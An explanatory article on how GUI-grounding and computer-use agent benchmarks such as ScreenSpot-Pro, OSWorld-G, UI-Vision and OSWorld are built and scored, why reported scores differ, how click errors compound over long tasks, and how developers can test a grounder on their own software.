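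This score leaves out much of what matters to a user. In the text editor, where the target is the dialog's Save button, it would treat these cases as follows:

| What the model does | Score | Result in the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks 2 pixels outside the button, on empty space | Miss | Nothing happens, and the agent can try again |
| Clicks Cancel | Miss | The dialog closes without saving |
| Right-clicks the Save button | Hit | The document isn't saved |
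| Clicks although no dialog is open | None, unless the test includes such items | The click goes to something else |

Two grounders that each miss 10 of 100 controls both score 90%, even if one's wrong clicks all land on empty space and the other's all land on Delete. A developer who cares about the difference has to record what each wrong click landed on.

Benchmarks also need a separate score for declining infeasible instructions, because a single average can't show whether a grounder lost points by missing controls or by failing to decline. OSWorld-G has 510 feasible and 54 infeasible instructions, so a grounder that always clicks can score at most 510/564, or 90.4%.

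### The main tests

| Test | Instructions | Screens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 1,272 | Phone, desktop and web | Labelling errors and cropped screenshots |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | The same, with corrected labels | Too easy for current models |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | Professional desktop software | Unusually high resolutions |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | Ordinary desktop software | Small, and papers count its items differently |
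| UI-Vision | 5,479 | Desktop software | Shares applications with a training dataset |

Li and colleagues criticise the original ScreenSpot for using screenshots cropped to part of the screen, which makes targets unrealistically large. The average target fills 2.01% of the picture, so a random click would hit the target about one time in 50. Version 2 corrected the labels, but Xie and colleagues considered it saturated in 2025, with scores around 90%. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, four models with 4 billion parameters score between 93.2% and 93.9% on version 2 and between 59.3% and 66.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

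ScreenSpot-Pro contains screenshots from 23 professional applications, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, across three operating systems. Li and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience of an application to record their normal work. When these experts pressed a shortcut key, a tool captured the screen, and they immediately drew a box around the target and wrote the instruction. At least two annotators then reviewed each item. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, so a random click would hit it about once in 1,400 tries.

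Xie and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary use. The experts also had display scaling switched off, and those with two monitors captured both in one screenshot. Controls therefore take up a smaller share of the screenshots than of most people's screens, so a low score doesn't mean a model will struggle with an ordinary web form.

**OSWorld-G** uses screenshots from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld, at 720p and 1080p. Annotators who knew the software well spent about half an hour on each item and checked difficult cases in the real program. Models did worst on items that require great precision, such as placing the cursor between a word and a number. Papers usually report results on a version with rewritten instructions that require no knowledge of the software, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model knows what an icon does.

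The grounding part of UI-Vision has 1,772 basic instructions, 1,772 that describe a control's function and 1,935 that describe its position. The official score is the average of the three category scores. In tests by Phoulady and Phoulady, Qwen3.6-27B scored 71.2% on basic instructions, 66.5% on function and 60.4% on position in a single pass over the full screenshot. The 5,479 instructions share only 1,156 images, so one confusing screen can cause several errors, and the test provides less independent evidence than the number of instructions suggests.

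*MMBench-GUI* (2026) has four levels, and only the second (L2) tests grounding. An "MMBench-GUI L2" score therefore measures single clicks rather than complete tasks. The third and fourth levels add a measure that combines efficiency and quality.

### ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 92.7%

When the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark appeared in January 2025, the best model Li and colleagues tested, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets. It reached 48.1% when GPT-4o proposed regions for it to search.

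In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.7% for that model without tools, which is about 115 misses in 1,581 attempts. Newer models may since have done better. The table compares it with other results from 2026, including those in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026):

| System | ScreenSpot-Pro | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | General model, no tools |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 87.9% | General model with repeated crops |
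| Claude Mythos | 87.3% | General model, no tools |
| GroundCascade | 85.3% | Two specialised models, up to five calls |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | General model, no tools |
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 76.6% | Specialised model |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 74.1% | Specialised open model |
| BiGrounder-4B | 66.6% | Small specialised model |

OpenAI lists the Mythos score under Claude Fable 5, and explains in a footnote that Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards.

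GroundCascade ranked first on the test's official leaderboard in November 2026, although two general models had higher scores without any added search. A leaderboard lists only submitted results, so its top score isn't necessarily the highest achieved.

To get its score, GroundCascade first has Indeed-UI-32B predict one point on the full screenshot and another on an enlarged crop around the first. If the two points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, the program accepts the second. Otherwise it runs a smaller model, Indeed-UI-8B. If the two models still disagree, the larger one predicts again from a crop that covers all the proposed points. This takes an average of 2.56 model calls per target and gets 42 more targets right than using the larger model's second prediction alone.

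Small open models have also improved greatly, but their results depend more on the test. BiGrounder-4B scores 93.9% on ScreenSpot-v2, 87.5% on MMBench-GUI L2, 69.5% on the rewritten OSWorld-G and 46.6% on UI-Vision. No single score represents the model's general accuracy, so a developer learns most from the test whose screens and instructions most resemble those the agent will receive.

### Different scores for the same model

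Published scores often differ because of how researchers ran the test:

| What differed | Model and test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| One look at the screen or two | Indeed-UI-32B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 73.7% and 82.7% |
| Prompt and serving software | Qwen3.6-27B, UI-Vision | 58.7% and 66.0% |
| Infeasible items included or left out | UI-Venus-2-27B, rewritten OSWorld-G | 79.1% and at most about 87.5% |
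| Research group and output format | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 19.8%, 26.8%, 27.6% and 29.7% |

The third row is partly an inference. Phoulady and Phoulady point out that no whole number of correct answers out of 510 rounds to UI-Venus-2's published score of 79.1%, but 446 out of 564 does. The score therefore probably includes the infeasible items. If all 446 correct answers were clicks on visible targets, UI-Venus-2 would score 87.5% (446/510) on those targets alone. GroundCascade's 88.4% covers only the 510 visible targets, so its lead may be about one point instead of nine.

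A very low score can indicate a technical mistake. Shi and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 41.3% on the rewritten OSWorld-G and 0.9% on UI-Vision. A model that finds over a quarter of ScreenSpot-Pro's tiny controls is unlikely to miss 99% of those in UI-Vision, so a wrong coordinate format is a likely explanation.

Training data that resembles one test can raise a model's score on that test but not on others. BiGrounder's data included GroundCUA, and ordinary supervised training on it raised the base model's UI-Vision score from 26.9% to 39.7%. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) trains a model on each test's screenshots and instructions, without the correct answers. This is a legitimate way to study adaptation, but the scores aren't comparable with those of models that weren't trained on the test screens.

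Accuracy scores also vary by chance. With 564 items and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way. For ScreenSpot-Pro at 85%, it is just under two. Testing two methods on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because the targets are equally hard for both tests. GroundCascade's gain of 2.66 points over the larger model's second look has a 95% confidence interval of 1.58 to 3.80.

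### Twenty clicks in a row

Suppose a task takes twenty clicks, a single miss ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent that hits 95% of controls would complete it 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). At 99%, it would do so 82% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the agent can repair half of its wrong clicks:

| Accuracy per click | No wrong click in twenty | Success if the agent repairs half of its errors |
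|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% |

Small differences between high accuracy scores can matter a great deal. Going from 95% to 99%, for example, removes four out of five errors.

Real errors are not independent, however. In Phoulady and Phoulady's figures for ScreenSpot-Pro, Indeed-UI-32B missed 416 targets with its first answer and 274 with its second, which used a crop around the first. If the errors were independent, it would have missed about 72 targets both times, but it missed 232. Part of the reason is that the crop may not contain the target. But the model also makes the same mistake when the target is clearly in view, so trying again is a poor remedy.

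Errors also cluster in particular applications. An agent that hits every control in half of its applications and 90% in the others averages 95%. If each task takes twenty clicks within one application, the agent completes 56% of tasks, compared with 36% if its errors were spread evenly. It completes every task in the easier applications but only 12% in the difficult ones. A developer who plans to use the agent in one of the difficult applications couldn't tell this from the overall average.

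A wrong click also doesn't always make a task fail. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers of failed runs look for the first consequential error, the earliest one that materially reduces the chance of finishing in the remaining steps. They don't count a harmless detour, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again. The recovery tests by Bu and colleagues showed that the rate at which agents repair real errors varies widely.

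### From static scores to live tasks

Better grounding can greatly improve an agent that locates controls poorly. Xie and colleagues report that grounding with JEDI raised success on OSWorld from 5% to 27%. The gain is much smaller when the agent already has a reasonable grounder. BiGrounder's average on the five static tests is 7.6 points above its base model's, but in live tasks it led by only 2.6 points on OSWorld and 3.5 on AndroidWorld.

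Models with similar static scores can also perform very differently in live tests. Shi and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 64.2% and Qwen3-VL-4B at 65.3% on the rewritten OSWorld-G, but at 19.1% and 40.2% on OSWorld with GPT-4o as the planner. Some of this difference may come from the test conditions, since they mark only the Qwen3-VL-4B baseline as their own measurement. But a grounder in a live agent also has to understand the planner's wording, produce the right type of action and cope with screens that result from earlier mistakes, none of which a static test covers.

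### OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0

Three tests of complete tasks have nearly the same name, and their scores mean different things.

OSWorld-Verified is the 2025 revision of OSWorld and still has 369 tasks. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives a human score of 72.4%. That figure matches the human result on the original test, so it probably predates the revision, and the models' lead over people is only approximate.

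OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so GPT-6 Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6% of them.

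Under strict scoring, a task counts only if the agent finishes all of it. The diary study with eight blind users by Kodandaram and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. GPT-5 completed 661 of the 1,258 commands, or 52.5%. It made some progress on another 431, completing an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps, and made no valid progress on the remaining 166. A partial score would be

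$$\frac{661 + 431 \times 0.683}{1258} \approx 0.76.$$

The same runs therefore give 52.5% or 76%. Partial scores are useful for comparing agents on long tasks that few of them finish, but they can overstate the value to the user. When one participant asked for a PDF of a Word document, the agent completed most of the steps, opening the export option and choosing PDF, but it produced no file because it never clicked the final Save button.

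The strict figure may also overstate how well the agent would do in everyday use. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped giving it kinds of tasks it had repeatedly failed. The other four models completed between 37.9% and 48.5% of the same commands. GPT-5's four-point lead over the best of them, Claude Sonnet, could be due to chance ($p = 0.071$).

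### Why agents fail, and when the score is wrong

Task scores also contain errors. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The mark was wrong in 23 runs (15.3%). The agent had completed 16 of these tasks in a way the checking program did not accept, and the other 7 were impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine without a battery.

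For OSWorld alone, 10 of the 57 sampled failures were wrongly scored. At that rate, an agent that scored 85% should have scored two or three points higher. The true correction could be larger for a strong agent, because impossible tasks make up more of its remaining failures as it learns to solve the others. The sample contained no successes, so it can't show how often a checking program accepts incorrect work.

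*VeriCUA* (2026) found the same problem while testing a program that verifies agents' work. The program accepted the results of 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker rejected, and the official checker was wrong in about 18 of them. Disputed runs alone don't give an overall error rate, but they confirm that a developer should look at the recorded screens before trying to fix a failure.

Dong and colleagues then looked for the earliest decisive mistake in the 122 genuine failures:

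| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

Only 9 of the 17 execution failures involved a wrong control or position. The most common problem, found in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". This group may include some missed clicks, since a click on empty space also has no effect. The two language models agreed only moderately on the types of failure, so the exact shares are uncertain.

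Grounding looks more important in the diary study, where grounding errors contributed to 147 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful runs (24.6%). This is partly because Kodandaram and colleagues gave each run every label that applied, while Dong and colleagues chose one cause per run and counted plans based on nonexistent features as planning errors. Even if perfect grounding had made all 147 runs succeed, GPT-5 would have completed 64% of the commands. In another 128 runs, it failed to find a control that was behind a menu or dialog. A grounder can't locate such a control until the agent opens the right menu or dialog.

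### Testing a grounder on one's own software

Published scores can narrow down the choice of model, but they can't replace a test on the screens where the agent will work. Such a test could go like this:

1. Collect screenshots from the real applications, at the resolution and scaling that users have. Screens from recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because people tend to tap well-labelled controls.
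2. Write instructions in the form that the planner will produce, with several wordings for some controls. Mark every control that would be acceptable and the right type of action.
3. Add instructions for controls that are missing from the screen, including some where a similar control is present.
4. Fix the model version, prompt, image size, coordinate format and number of calls per target, and record them with the results.
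5. Report accuracy separately for each application and for text and icons. List the wrong clicks that would have caused harm, and give the rates of correct and mistaken refusals.
6. Run complete tasks with the same grounder, and inspect the failures before blaming it for them.

The number of test items needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants to prove. With 200 items and a score of 95%, the margin of error is three percentage points. Even a perfect score on 300 representative, independent items shows only that accuracy is probably above 99%. An agent with 99% accuracy that can't correct its mistakes would still fail almost one in five tasks that take twenty clicks.
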